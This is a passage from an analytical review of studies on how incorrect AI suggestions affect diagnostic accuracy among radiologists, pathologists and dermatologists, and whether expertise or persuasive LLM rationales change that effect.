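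Seniority clearly doesn't prevent this effect, but the study can't show whether novices do worse, because no novices took part. They might even lose fewer cancers because they find fewer on their own. For example, a trainee who finds 4 of the 14 alone can't lose 5. In an editorial accompanying the full paper (*Radiology*, July 2026), Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. That is sensible given how trainees respond to false marks, but it doesn't follow from a study of senior readers.

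These readers were also less expert with AI than with mammograms. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the limitations Taib's team acknowledge include the readers' limited exposure to AI and the use of a single company's software.

### The order of the two rounds

Every reader worked without AI first, so anything else that changed between the rounds would look like an effect of the AI. Remembering the images would probably have helped the readers, which would make the fall in sensitivity harder to explain. A more serious possibility is that they became less willing to recall women for further tests. Both results in the table fit that explanation, since the median reader recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed (down from 10 to 5 or 6) and fewer of the healthy women with false marks (down from 11 to 8 or 9).

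A general change of this kind probably doesn't fully explain the fall in recalls, which was steeper for the missed cancers than for the false alarms. Hall also quotes Taib's team as finding that readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. A general change between rounds should have affected the other cases too.

### What the eye tracking adds

Cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03), a difference of about 6%. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for images without marks, and over that time the difference comes to less than one fixation.

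On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without, a difference of a fiftieth of a second. (AuntMinnie assigns the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues assigns them to the false alarms.)

In a comment quoted by Hall, Taib's team say that reduced search effort led to the undetected lesions. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes further and says the eye tracking explained the mechanism. The differences are too small to support this claim. They are also averages over the whole image, so they can't show whether a reader who missed a cancer ever looked at it. The reader may have seen the cancer and dismissed it, though a single skipped glance could also have caused the miss.

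There is other evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI detected cancer more accurately overall, and that they spent more time on suspicious areas of a mammogram and less on the rest of the breast. This way of searching is efficient when the AI is right, but it leaves less time for the areas where a cancer the AI missed would be.

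### Are false alarms really less harmful?

Taib and colleagues suggest that companies should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss false alarms. Clauser also thinks these experienced readers showed good judgement in handling the false marks. But even with the AI, the median reader recalled 8 or 9 of the 14 healthy women. The readers had recalled 11 of them without any marks, so the images looked suspicious to people too.

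Some of the "false alarms" may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie describes a healthy mammogram on which the AI placed two marks with scores of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area as suspicious without AI, but only two did so with it. A score of 35 draws attention to a region but also suggests that cancer is unlikely there.

An earlier Swedish experiment used software from the same company and treated any score below 40 as negative. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three breast radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and two of the three then discussed any case either had flagged. They did this first without AI and again six weeks later with it. Their sensitivity fell from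 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had previously missed.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues interpret this as the radiologists shifting toward the AI's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Working alone on a test with many cancers, the radiologists had flagged 59% of the women for discussion. The AI, whose threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, flagged only 36%. Moving toward the AI therefore meant clearing more women, both with and without cancer. This could also explain both of Taib's results without assuming any special skill at spotting false alarms.

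If that is right, an AI that flags abnormalities more forcefully should also produce more false recalls. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) found this on chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Five radiologists read 90 images without AI, then with three versions of an invented AI that labelled each image only "normal" or "abnormal". An experimenter also read each label aloud. On four cancers that the AI labelled normal, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI. On eight healthy images that it labelled abnormal, their false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

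The miss rates rest on only 20 readings per version, and the unaided round again came first. But the false alarms clearly did harm here. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of its misses and about three-quarters of its false alarms, which also suggests that readers follow both kinds of error at similar rates. Taib's advice to companies therefore carries a risk, because software set to miss fewer cancers will usually mark more healthy tissue, and readers won't always dismiss those marks. Extra marks also take time. Taib's readers spent a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on images with none.

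Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also counted how often each reader cleared a woman with AI after flagging her without it. The first reader did so 66 times, and 25 of those women had cancer. The second reader did so 102 times, and 32 had cancer. We can't tell from these figures whether experience helped, partly because the paper is inconsistent about which reader had more. According to the methods section, the second reader had more than 5 years in breast imaging, and the two radiologists who shared the first reader's role each had more than 10. But in a note to the results, the second reader is described as the more experienced one.

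Nearly all of the changes (64 of the first reader's 66 and 97 of the second reader's 102) involved mammograms that the reader, working alone, had placed in BI-RADS category 3, probably benign. The readers had therefore noticed something on these images without the AI. With the AI, they seldom cleared a woman whose mammogram they had put in category 4 or 5.

### Lessons from older software

Researchers first measured this problem with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Pesapane writes that American clinics adopted CAD widely and were paid for using it, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit.

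Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of the cancers. It put no marks on nine of those 20 cases and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. The readers found so few of these 20 cancers that the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD, to see whether the cases were hard in themselves.

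| How CAD marked the cancer | Cancers | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Only in the wrong places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Not at all | 9 | 46% | 21% |

The cases were hard. Senior readers who re-examined them judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers found 54% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 33% with it. The gap was smaller where the software had marked the wrong places, at 67% without CAD and 55% with it.

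Because different people read with and without CAD, the order of the rounds can't explain the gap. But the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the CAD group did 9 percentage points worse even on the correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the CAD group was less inclined to recall women in general. If so, subtracting it from the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers leaves about 16 points. The study has a different weakness from Taib's, but its result is in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely.

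Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead readers. Readers may become complacent and stop searching too soon, or they may notice an abnormality but take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. In the second case, they would be using software designed to help them find abnormalities to interpret them instead. This second explanation also fits the Swedish experiment, where readers mostly changed their minds about findings that had already looked doubtful.

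The readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, and nobody told them that the software would perform worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

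Familiarity with the software therefore didn't alert these readers to its decline. In her editorial, quoted by Hall, Clauser similarly warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good present-day AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

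### Do the best readers lose the most?

Alberdi and colleagues gave no results by seniority, but the same team later went back to the earlier trial to see whether CAD affected good and poor readers differently (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*). In that trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, including 60 with cancer, both with and without CAD and in random order. The original researchers had found no significant average effect, and no evidence that the effect differed between able and less able readers.

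Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's skill from the readings without CAD:

$$\text{discriminating ability} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 .$$

A reader who recalls 80% of the women with cancer and clears 85% of those without it scores 0.65, while one who recalls women at random scores about 0. The researchers also scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

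They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other quantities. One model estimated the probability that a reader of ability $s$ would recall a cancer of difficulty $d$ with CAD, and another the same probability without it. The effect of CAD is the difference:

$$\text{impact}(d,s) = p_{\text{with CAD}}(d,s) - p_{\text{without CAD}}(d,s) .$$

A plot of these estimates suggested where to divide the readers and the cancers into groups. The researchers then went back to the actual decisions and compared sensitivity in those groups:

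- The 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
- The six most discriminating readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers with CAD (3.4 to 25.7).

The gain was less than one extra cancer per reader, and the loss was about two of the 15 hard cancers. This is the most direct evidence that skill can make a reader more vulnerable, but it is weak. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where CAD appeared to help or hurt, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

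Luck could also explain some of the best readers' fall, because the researchers used the same unaided readings to pick those readers and to measure how far they fell. Without CAD, the top six found 40.4% of the hard cancers and the others found 29.3%. If that whole advantage had been luck, the six would have scored about 11 percentage points lower on any other reading, even if the software had no effect. That fall is well within the confidence interval. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered much, because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with sensitivity (p = 0.08). But that result was close to significance, and the six did find more of the hard cancers without CAD.

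The 15 hard cancers also included 4 that CAD had marked correctly, so the result isn't only about cancers CAD missed. When the researchers looked only at cancers it had failed to mark correctly, they found no statistically significant effect. The result is still plausible, because a reader who can find difficult cancers without CAD has more of those detections to lose.

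## Do specialists in pathology and dermatology resist wrong AI diagnoses better than juniors?

Experienced pathologists and dermatologists change their answers less after AI advice than their junior colleagues do. But they seem to discount good advice along with bad, and wrong advice still makes them miss some diagnoses they would otherwise get right. Pathologists examine tissue samples through a microscope or on a screen, and the dermatologists in these experiments looked at photographs of moles and other marks on the skin. Unlike a radiologist searching for a hidden cancer, they usually have the suspicious tissue in view, so the AI's errors are mostly wrong names for something they can already see. If knowing the disease protects anyone from bad advice, it should protect specialists in these two fields.

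### Telling two liver cancers apart

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues asked 11 pathologists to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver (*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, 2020). The distinction affects treatment because doctors can offer a liver transplant for hepatocellular carcinoma but often rule one out for cholangiocarcinoma.

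Each pathologist read the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They had AI for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. The order of the sessions therefore can't explain the AI's effect, though it might in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues.

| Group | Pathologists | Years of independent practice | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
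|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the digestive system | 3 | 8, 8 and 35 | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Specialists in other areas | 3 | 16, 25 and 29 | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| Trainees | 3 | None | 85.8% | 89.6% |
| Recently qualified | 2 | 1 each | 96.9% | 93.1% |

Years of practice did not reliably predict accuracy. The two recently qualified pathologists made the fewest errors without AI, probably because they had just seen these cancers in their fellowship training. The specialists in other areas made the most, despite 16 to 29 years of practice, and none of them had diagnosed either cancer in at least five years.

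The AI was wrong in 139 of the 880 aided readings. In those readings, the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about a quarter of their odds without AI (odds ratio 0.253, 95% confidence interval 0.126 to 0.507). When the AI was right, their odds were about 4.3 times as high as without it.

Kiani and colleagues write that both effects held at every level of experience. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their statistical model, as they describe it, allows some groups to be more accurate than others but estimates a single effect of AI for everyone. They don't describe testing whether that effect differed between groups. Such a test would also have had little data, since 139 wrong suggestions come to only about 38 for each group of three pathologists.

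Even if the odds ratio really were the same for everyone, specialists would lose fewer diagnoses. Suppose that wrong advice multiplies everybody's odds by 0.253. A specialist in the digestive system who is right 94.6% of the time unaided has odds of about 17.5 to 1, so

$$17.5 \times 0.253 \approx 4.4, \qquad \frac{4.4}{1 + 4.4} \approx 82\% .$$

A specialist in another area starts at 84.2%, or odds of about 5.3 to 1, and by the same calculation falls to 57%. The digestive specialist loses about 13 percentage points, or 14% of their initially correct answers, while the other specialist loses about 27 points, or 32%. The same odds ratio can therefore accompany a harmful-switch rate more than twice as high among the less skilled. These figures are only illustrative, because the slides the AI got wrong were probably harder than average.

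The groups are also hard to compare because the pathologists chose which parts of each slide to send to the AI, so its errors differed from reader to reader. Kiani and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have chosen carelessly when the diagnosis seemed obvious. If specialists found more slides obvious, more of the AI's wrong suggestions to them may have been on easy slides, where anyone would have rejected them.

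The researchers also suspect that pathologists relied on the AI more when a slide was difficult. On the most difficult tumours, whose cells no longer resemble the tissue they came from, accuracy was 76% without AI and 31% when the AI was wrong. On the easier tumours, it was 91.7% without AI and 65.4% when the AI was wrong. Accuracy fell much more on the difficult tumours in percentage points (45 against 26), but the odds of a correct diagnosis fell by similar proportions, to about a seventh of the unaided level on the difficult tumours and a sixth on the easier ones. Whether difficulty increased deference therefore depends on which measure is used. The unaided percentages also cover all tumours of that difficulty, not just those the AI got wrong, so part of each fall probably arose because the slides the AI got wrong were harder.

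The two recently qualified pathologists were the only group that did worse overall with AI, with 149 correct readings out of 160, down from 155. Six readings are too few to prove anything, but the pattern resembles what Povyakalo and colleagues reported for the best readers of mammograms, who had little to gain from the software and more to lose. Across all 11 pathologists, AI did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The improvement became significant (p = 0.045) only when the researchers excluded the two recently qualified pathologists.

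### Cancers missed in the larynx

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, looked more closely at individual mistakes. Eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies, most of them from the larynx (the voice box), once with AI and once without. The two sessions were at least two weeks apart, and their order was random for each pathologist. Three of the pathologists specialized in head and neck pathology, and two were newly qualified.

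The pathologists placed each biopsy in one of four categories: normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can turn into cancer, and high-grade is the more advanced form. Invasive carcinoma is cancer that has grown into the tissue beneath. The AI suggested a category and gave a confidence score based on how far its top category was ahead of the second. The screen labelled each score as high or low.

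Overall, the AI helped the pathologists find cancer. Their sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, so in 312 readings of cancerous slides they missed 35 cancers with AI and about 54 without it.

In 19 of the 35 misses, the AI had missed the cancer too. These 19 all came from six slides. Some had tissue that had been crushed or cut at a slant, and one had a cancer hidden under a normal surface. The AI's sensitivity implies that it missed no other cancers. Eight pathologists read each slide, so there were 48 aided readings in which the AI missed a cancer. The pathologists still recognised the cancer in 29 of them (60%).

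In only five of the 19 joint misses, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI. These five harmful switches, spread over four slides, make up about 10% of the 48 readings. In the other 14, the pathologist missed the cancer both with and without the AI, so Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues go too far in describing all 19 as errors induced by the AI. Some of the five may also be ordinary reversals between sessions, since nobody in this study read the slides twice without AI.

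The researchers also argue that specialists made less dangerous mistakes than non-specialists, citing four readers as examples. Two who were not established specialists, one newly qualified and one in general community practice, followed the AI when it misdiagnosed a cancer as low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. A community pathologist who specialised in the head and neck accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia, which is also wrong but closer to the truth. An academic specialist rejected the AI's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade dysplasia.

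Of these four, only the academic specialist partly corrected the AI's error. The community specialist accepted the AI's answer, as the non-specialists did, and made a milder error only because the AI's error was milder. The claim that specialists make less severe errors therefore depends heavily on one person's partial correction.

The same example weakens the paper's conclusion about confidence scores. All six slides carried a low confidence score, and Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists ignored it. But the community specialist also accepted a suggestion with a low score. Across the experiment, pathologists disagreed with the AI in 32% of readings, with no significant difference between panel members. The researchers recommend making low-confidence suggestions more prominent for less experienced readers, for example with a pop-up alert, but on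 this evidence some specialists would need the alert too.

The label may still have influenced the group somewhat. The researchers measured agreement with the reference diagnoses using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the AI's confidence was high, average kappa rose from 0.731 without AI to 0.809 with it. When its confidence was low, kappa hardly changed, from 0.522 to 0.533. The pathologists may have given less weight to the uncertain suggestions, or they may have followed correct and incorrect ones in numbers that cancelled out.

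### Estimating the share of tumour cells

The larynx study had too few harmful switches to compare groups of pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure the effect of experience statistically, with 28 participants who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below 25%, the minimum for one common test.

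When there was no time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with AI. But the AI moved more estimates to the wrong side of the 25% line (38) than to the right side (29).

Rosbach and colleagues did not break down the 38 harmful switches by experience. They analysed reliance instead, using the absolute-distance version of the weight of advice. Their model gives the following changes in reliance.

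| Difference between readers or readings | Change in reliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One band more experience | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| One point more confident without AI | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
| One point more confident with AI | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At average confidence, the model predicts a reliance of about 0.65 in the lowest of the four experience bands and 0.47 in the highest. If pathologists first estimated 30% and the AI estimated 70%, both groups would move a long way, to about 56% in the lowest band and about 49% in the highest.

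Time pressure increased reliance by about as much as moving up one band of experience reduced it. Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images, and their average reliance was 0.54 on those and 0.48 on the rest.

The estimate for juniors is unreliable because only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience, while 15 had more than 15 years. The analysis mostly compares experienced pathologists with even more experienced ones. It also combines right and wrong advice, so a lower score may mean that senior pathologists spotted more of the AI's errors or simply that they paid less attention to its advice.

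Another possible explanation is that senior pathologists give more consistent estimates, which would lower their reliance scores even if they treated the AI exactly as juniors do. The measure compares estimates from two sessions and counts any change as reliance, including ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a pathologist estimates 30% in the first session, ignores an AI estimate of 35% in the second, and happens to say 40%. The reliance score is then 10 / (5 + 10), or 0.67.

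The results for confidence are also hard to interpret. Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, though this result is borderline (p = 0.050). Those who were surer of their AI-assisted estimate relied on the AI more, but they may have followed it because they felt confident, or felt confident because their answer was close to the AI's.

### Dermatologists who change their minds

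In *Do physicians value decision support?* (2005), Dreiseitl and Binder asked 52 dermatologists to rate 25 images of skin lesions and decide whether to remove each lesion. They then saw a recommendation from software that predated current AI and could revise their answers. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when the software contradicted it.

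If juniors change their diagnoses to match the AI more often than seniors do, that doesn't by itself show poor judgement. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the software is right 80% of the time, a junior 60% and a senior 90%, and their errors are independent. When the junior and the software disagree, the junior is wrong about 73% of the time. The figure for the senior is about 31%. It is therefore sensible for the junior to usually defer to the software. Deferring becomes a problem when the junior can't tell in which disagreements the software is wrong.

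In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) found that good AI can benefit non-expert clinicians, and that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of expertise, including experts. Specialists are therefore not immune to wrong advice, but they could still change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one less often than novices do.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong AI advice led people working in dermatology to abandon a correct answer. The 223 participants had between 0 and 50 years of experience, with an average of 15.5. Each looked at 24 images of skin lesions and rated them on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating on a similar scale and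 could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on 5 of the 24 images and told participants it was 80% accurate.

| | AI right (4,237 judgements) | AI wrong (1,115 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's rating | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing it | 70.5% | 43.9% |

When the AI was wrong, dermatologists' first answer was correct in 569 judgements, and they switched to a wrong answer in 82 of these, a harmful-switch rate of 14.4%. Their first answer was wrong in the other 546 judgements, and they corrected it in 3. This supports the assumption behind the catch rate, introduced above, that people who start out wrong rarely recover when the AI agrees with them.

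The AI did not cause most of the errors on these images. The dermatologists made 625 wrong judgements after seeing its wrong ratings, but 543 of those had been wrong before they saw the ratings. Küper and colleagues chose the five images at random, but the images happened to be harder than the others (first row of the table). The gap of 16 percentage points is too large to be chance if each dermatologist had a different set of five, so everyone probably saw wrong advice on the same five images. Results from so few images may not apply to others.

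The definition of a correct answer may also make the dermatologists look more easily misled than they were. An answer of 61 or more counted as malignant, 40 or less counted as benign, and anything in between counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a melanoma would therefore have gone from correct to wrong while still leaning slightly towards cancer. Some of the 82 harmful switches may be small drops in confidence like this.

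Liu's stress-test analysis reports the same fall in accuracy, from .510 to .439, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 9.0 percentage points. Liu reanalysed the data from these 223 dermatologists, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The analysis does not break the result down by experience.

### Does a dermatologist's experience help?

Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists were slightly better at keeping their correct answers when the AI was wrong. They estimated how much of this effect comes through trust, on the theory that experienced dermatologists trust the AI less and therefore follow it less. Through lower trust, each additional year of experience raised the share of correct answers kept by about 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.3). At that rate, thirty years of experience would add about 3 percentage points to an average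 of 85.6%.

The full effect of experience could be larger, because the researchers found that it also affected the weight of advice other than through trust. But the part they could attribute to trust is so small that a hospital would hardly notice it when choosing between two dermatologists.

More experienced dermatologists also accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, and each year of experience had about the same effect (−0.001) as it did for wrong suggestions. Over thirty years, this would add up to a loss of 3 percentage points, which would matter more for correct suggestions because dermatologists as a group corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Experienced dermatologists seem to be slightly more sceptical of all the AI's advice.

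The dermatologists' years of experience did not correlate significantly with their accuracy, either before or after they saw the AI's advice. The 62 with five years or less were right 63.5% of the time on their own, and the 161 with more than five years were right 64.1% of the time. With AI, the two groups gained 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison can't show which group resisted wrong advice better, because it combines gains from right suggestions with losses from wrong ones. But it suggests that years in dermatology were a poor measure of skill at this task, so the study is better evidence about seniority than about task expertise.

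The dermatologists as a group weren't especially good at telling right advice from wrong. They gave up 14.4% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but only 10.0% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. If they had been good at this, the second figure would have been higher. This may be partly because the five misleading images were hard, so the dermatologists were less sure of even their correct answers. Küper and colleagues found that the weight of advice was higher for correct suggestions, but the difference was very small (Cohen's d was 0.1, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect).

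Tschandl and colleagues found that bad advice can mislead experts. Küper and colleagues' result doesn't really contradict this, although they conclude that it does. Their dermatologists, who had 15.5 years of experience on average, gave up 82 correct answers after bad advice. The newer result adds only that more years of experience were associated with giving up slightly fewer correct answers.

A comparison with people who had no professional training suggests a larger difference. Liu also analysed an experiment with the same structure, in which 244 lay participants judged the period of artworks. On the five items with misleading advice, their accuracy before the advice was 51.2%, almost the same as the dermatologists'. After the advice, it fell by 17 percentage points to 34.0%, compared with a fall of 7 points for the dermatologists. The lay participants kept an average of 67% of their correct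 answers, while the dermatologists kept 85%. Because the two groups started with similar accuracy, a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. However, Liu points out that the tasks and the people differed in many other ways. A mistake about a painting also matters less than one about a melanoma. The lay participants accepted about three times as many of the AI's useful corrections as well (31% against 10%), which again fits a general difference in openness to advice.

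### Comparing pathologists with dermatologists

In both pathology and dermatology, people with more years of experience gave less weight to the AI's advice, but neither study of reliance shows that they were better at spotting its errors. Specialists in both fields also abandoned correct diagnoses after receiving wrong advice from the AI.

Rosbach's pathologists had an average reliance of 0.51, as if they moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, while Küper's dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way. Harmful switches made up 6.8% of all the pathologists' aided judgements and 1.5% of the dermatologists'.

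The studies differ too much to show whether dermatologists are more independent than pathologists. Rosbach's AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, compared with 5 in 24 for the AI the dermatologists used, so the pathologists had more chances to be misled. The dermatologists also saw their first answer beside the AI's moments after giving it, which may have encouraged them to keep their own. The pathologists made a fresh estimate after two weeks, and the reliance score counted any inconsistency between their two estimates as a response to the AI. Küper's version of the weight of advice counts moves away from the AI as negative, so random changes tend to cancel out.

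Rosbach and colleagues support their figure with a second analysis, which predicts each pathologist's aided estimate from their unaided estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). This doesn't solve the problem, because even a pathologist who ignored the AI would seem to partly follow it. A careful second estimate and a reasonably good AI estimate both tend to be near the true percentage. A control group that made both estimates without AI would show how much of the 0.44 comes from the AI's influence.

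In the liver study, pathologists who worked with these cancers, or had recently trained on them, were clearly more accurate than colleagues with more years but no recent practice. Among the dermatologists, years of experience made no clear difference to accuracy, but those with more experience trusted the AI slightly less. Recent practice may therefore protect readers from wrong AI advice by improving their unaided diagnoses, while long service may mainly make them more sceptical. No experiment in either specialty has separated these two effects by testing skill on one set of cases and counting switches from right to wrong diagnoses on another.

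## Does expertise protect against wrong advice that comes with persuasive reasons?

The AI systems in the experiments above gave a mark, a category or a number, with at most a confidence score or a heatmap. A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, also writes out reasons for its answer. A doctor can check these reasons one by one, which should make errors easier to catch. But the reasons may also convince a doctor without a firm opinion, even if the answer is wrong.

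Some errors in such an argument are much harder to find than others. If an LLM describes a nodule that isn't in the image, anyone who looks carefully can notice. If it describes a real nodule but gets a medical fact wrong, the reader has to know the fact. The error is hardest to find when only the conclusion is false. The findings are all real and fit the proposed disease, but they fit another disease better. To reject the argument, the reader has to think of the disease that the LLM left out, which is where expertise should help most.

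### Ten readers of chest images

Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital tested whether expertise protects against wrong advice that comes with persuasive reasons, in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET scans, with suggestions and written rationales from an LLM. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes two set-ups. In one, GPT-5 received clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the same clinical information and the images themselves, and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie credits the written descriptions with the improvement, but the model also changed, so either or both could explain it.

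If both set-ups covered all 100 cases, the weaker one produced 73 of the 97 wrong suggestions. The results for wrong advice would then mostly show how readers respond to a model that is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Readers who noticed the high error rate probably became more sceptical than they would be of a product that a hospital might buy.

The researchers also scored the quality of the rationales. Better rationales lowered the odds of a reader rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% (odds ratio 0.79), but raised the odds of a reader accepting a wrong one by 71% (odds ratio 1.71). More expert readers, by contrast, had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and confident readers also had lower odds (odds ratio 0.80).

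These ratios don't show how often experts were still misled, and AuntMinnie's article gives no acceptance rates. The table below calculates acceptance rates from three hypothetical starting rates. It assumes that 1.71 is the effect of one extra point of rationale quality on a five-point scale, that 0.54 is the difference between a high-expertise and a low-expertise reader, and that the two effects multiply.

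| Reader and rationale | Wrong suggestions accepted, low start | Middle start | High start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low expertise, weaker rationale | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Low expertise, better rationale | 30% | 53% | 72% |
| High expertise, weaker rationale | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| High expertise, better rationale | 19% | 38% | 58% |

On these assumptions, one extra point of rationale quality cancels nearly all the benefit of expertise (1.71 × 0.54 ≈ 0.92). Song's team writes that expertise "may serve as a safeguard", but an effect of this size would still let many errors through.

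In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump on the front of her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a usually benign growth from the membrane around the lungs. The LLM suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive cancer. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura into the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. A solitary fibrous tumour can look like that too, so the description did little to help readers choose between the two diagnoses. Four of the five readers who judged this case accepted the suggestion, so if at least two of the five were experts, at least one expert accepted it.

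In another case, a persuasive rationale helped readers reach the right diagnosis. Three of five readers first misdiagnosed a man with diabetes who had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. The LLM gave the correct diagnosis with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers then got it right.

The evidence on expertise is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. AuntMinnie separates high-expertise from low-expertise readers but doesn't report how the groups were defined or how many readers were in each. There were only ten readers in total, so there can't have been many experts, and one or two unusually sceptical people could account for much of the effect. AuntMinnie also doesn't specify whether shared errors counted as acceptance. If they did, the experts could look more resistant than they were.

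Expertise also roughly doubled the odds of what AuntMinnie calls effective interaction with the LLM (odds ratio 2.06), which presumably means accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. High model confidence nearly quadrupled those odds (odds ratio 3.82), but its effect was weaker among experts. This suggests that less expert readers relied more on the model's apparent confidence.

### When step-by-step reasons help

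Better rationales made wrong suggestions more acceptable in Song's study, but doctors aren't necessarily safer with no reasons at all. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third gave a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of the same 20 cases.

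| Output | LLM correct | Followed when the LLM was right | Followed when the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

There are ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct explanations separately from those with flawed ones. In the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the LLM's top diagnosis.

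Radiologists who received a step-by-step explanation were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those who received a short answer, and they were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM. Spitzer and colleagues think the visible reasoning helped them find the errors. Radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses did much worse, perhaps because the list seemed complete, so they stopped thinking of others.

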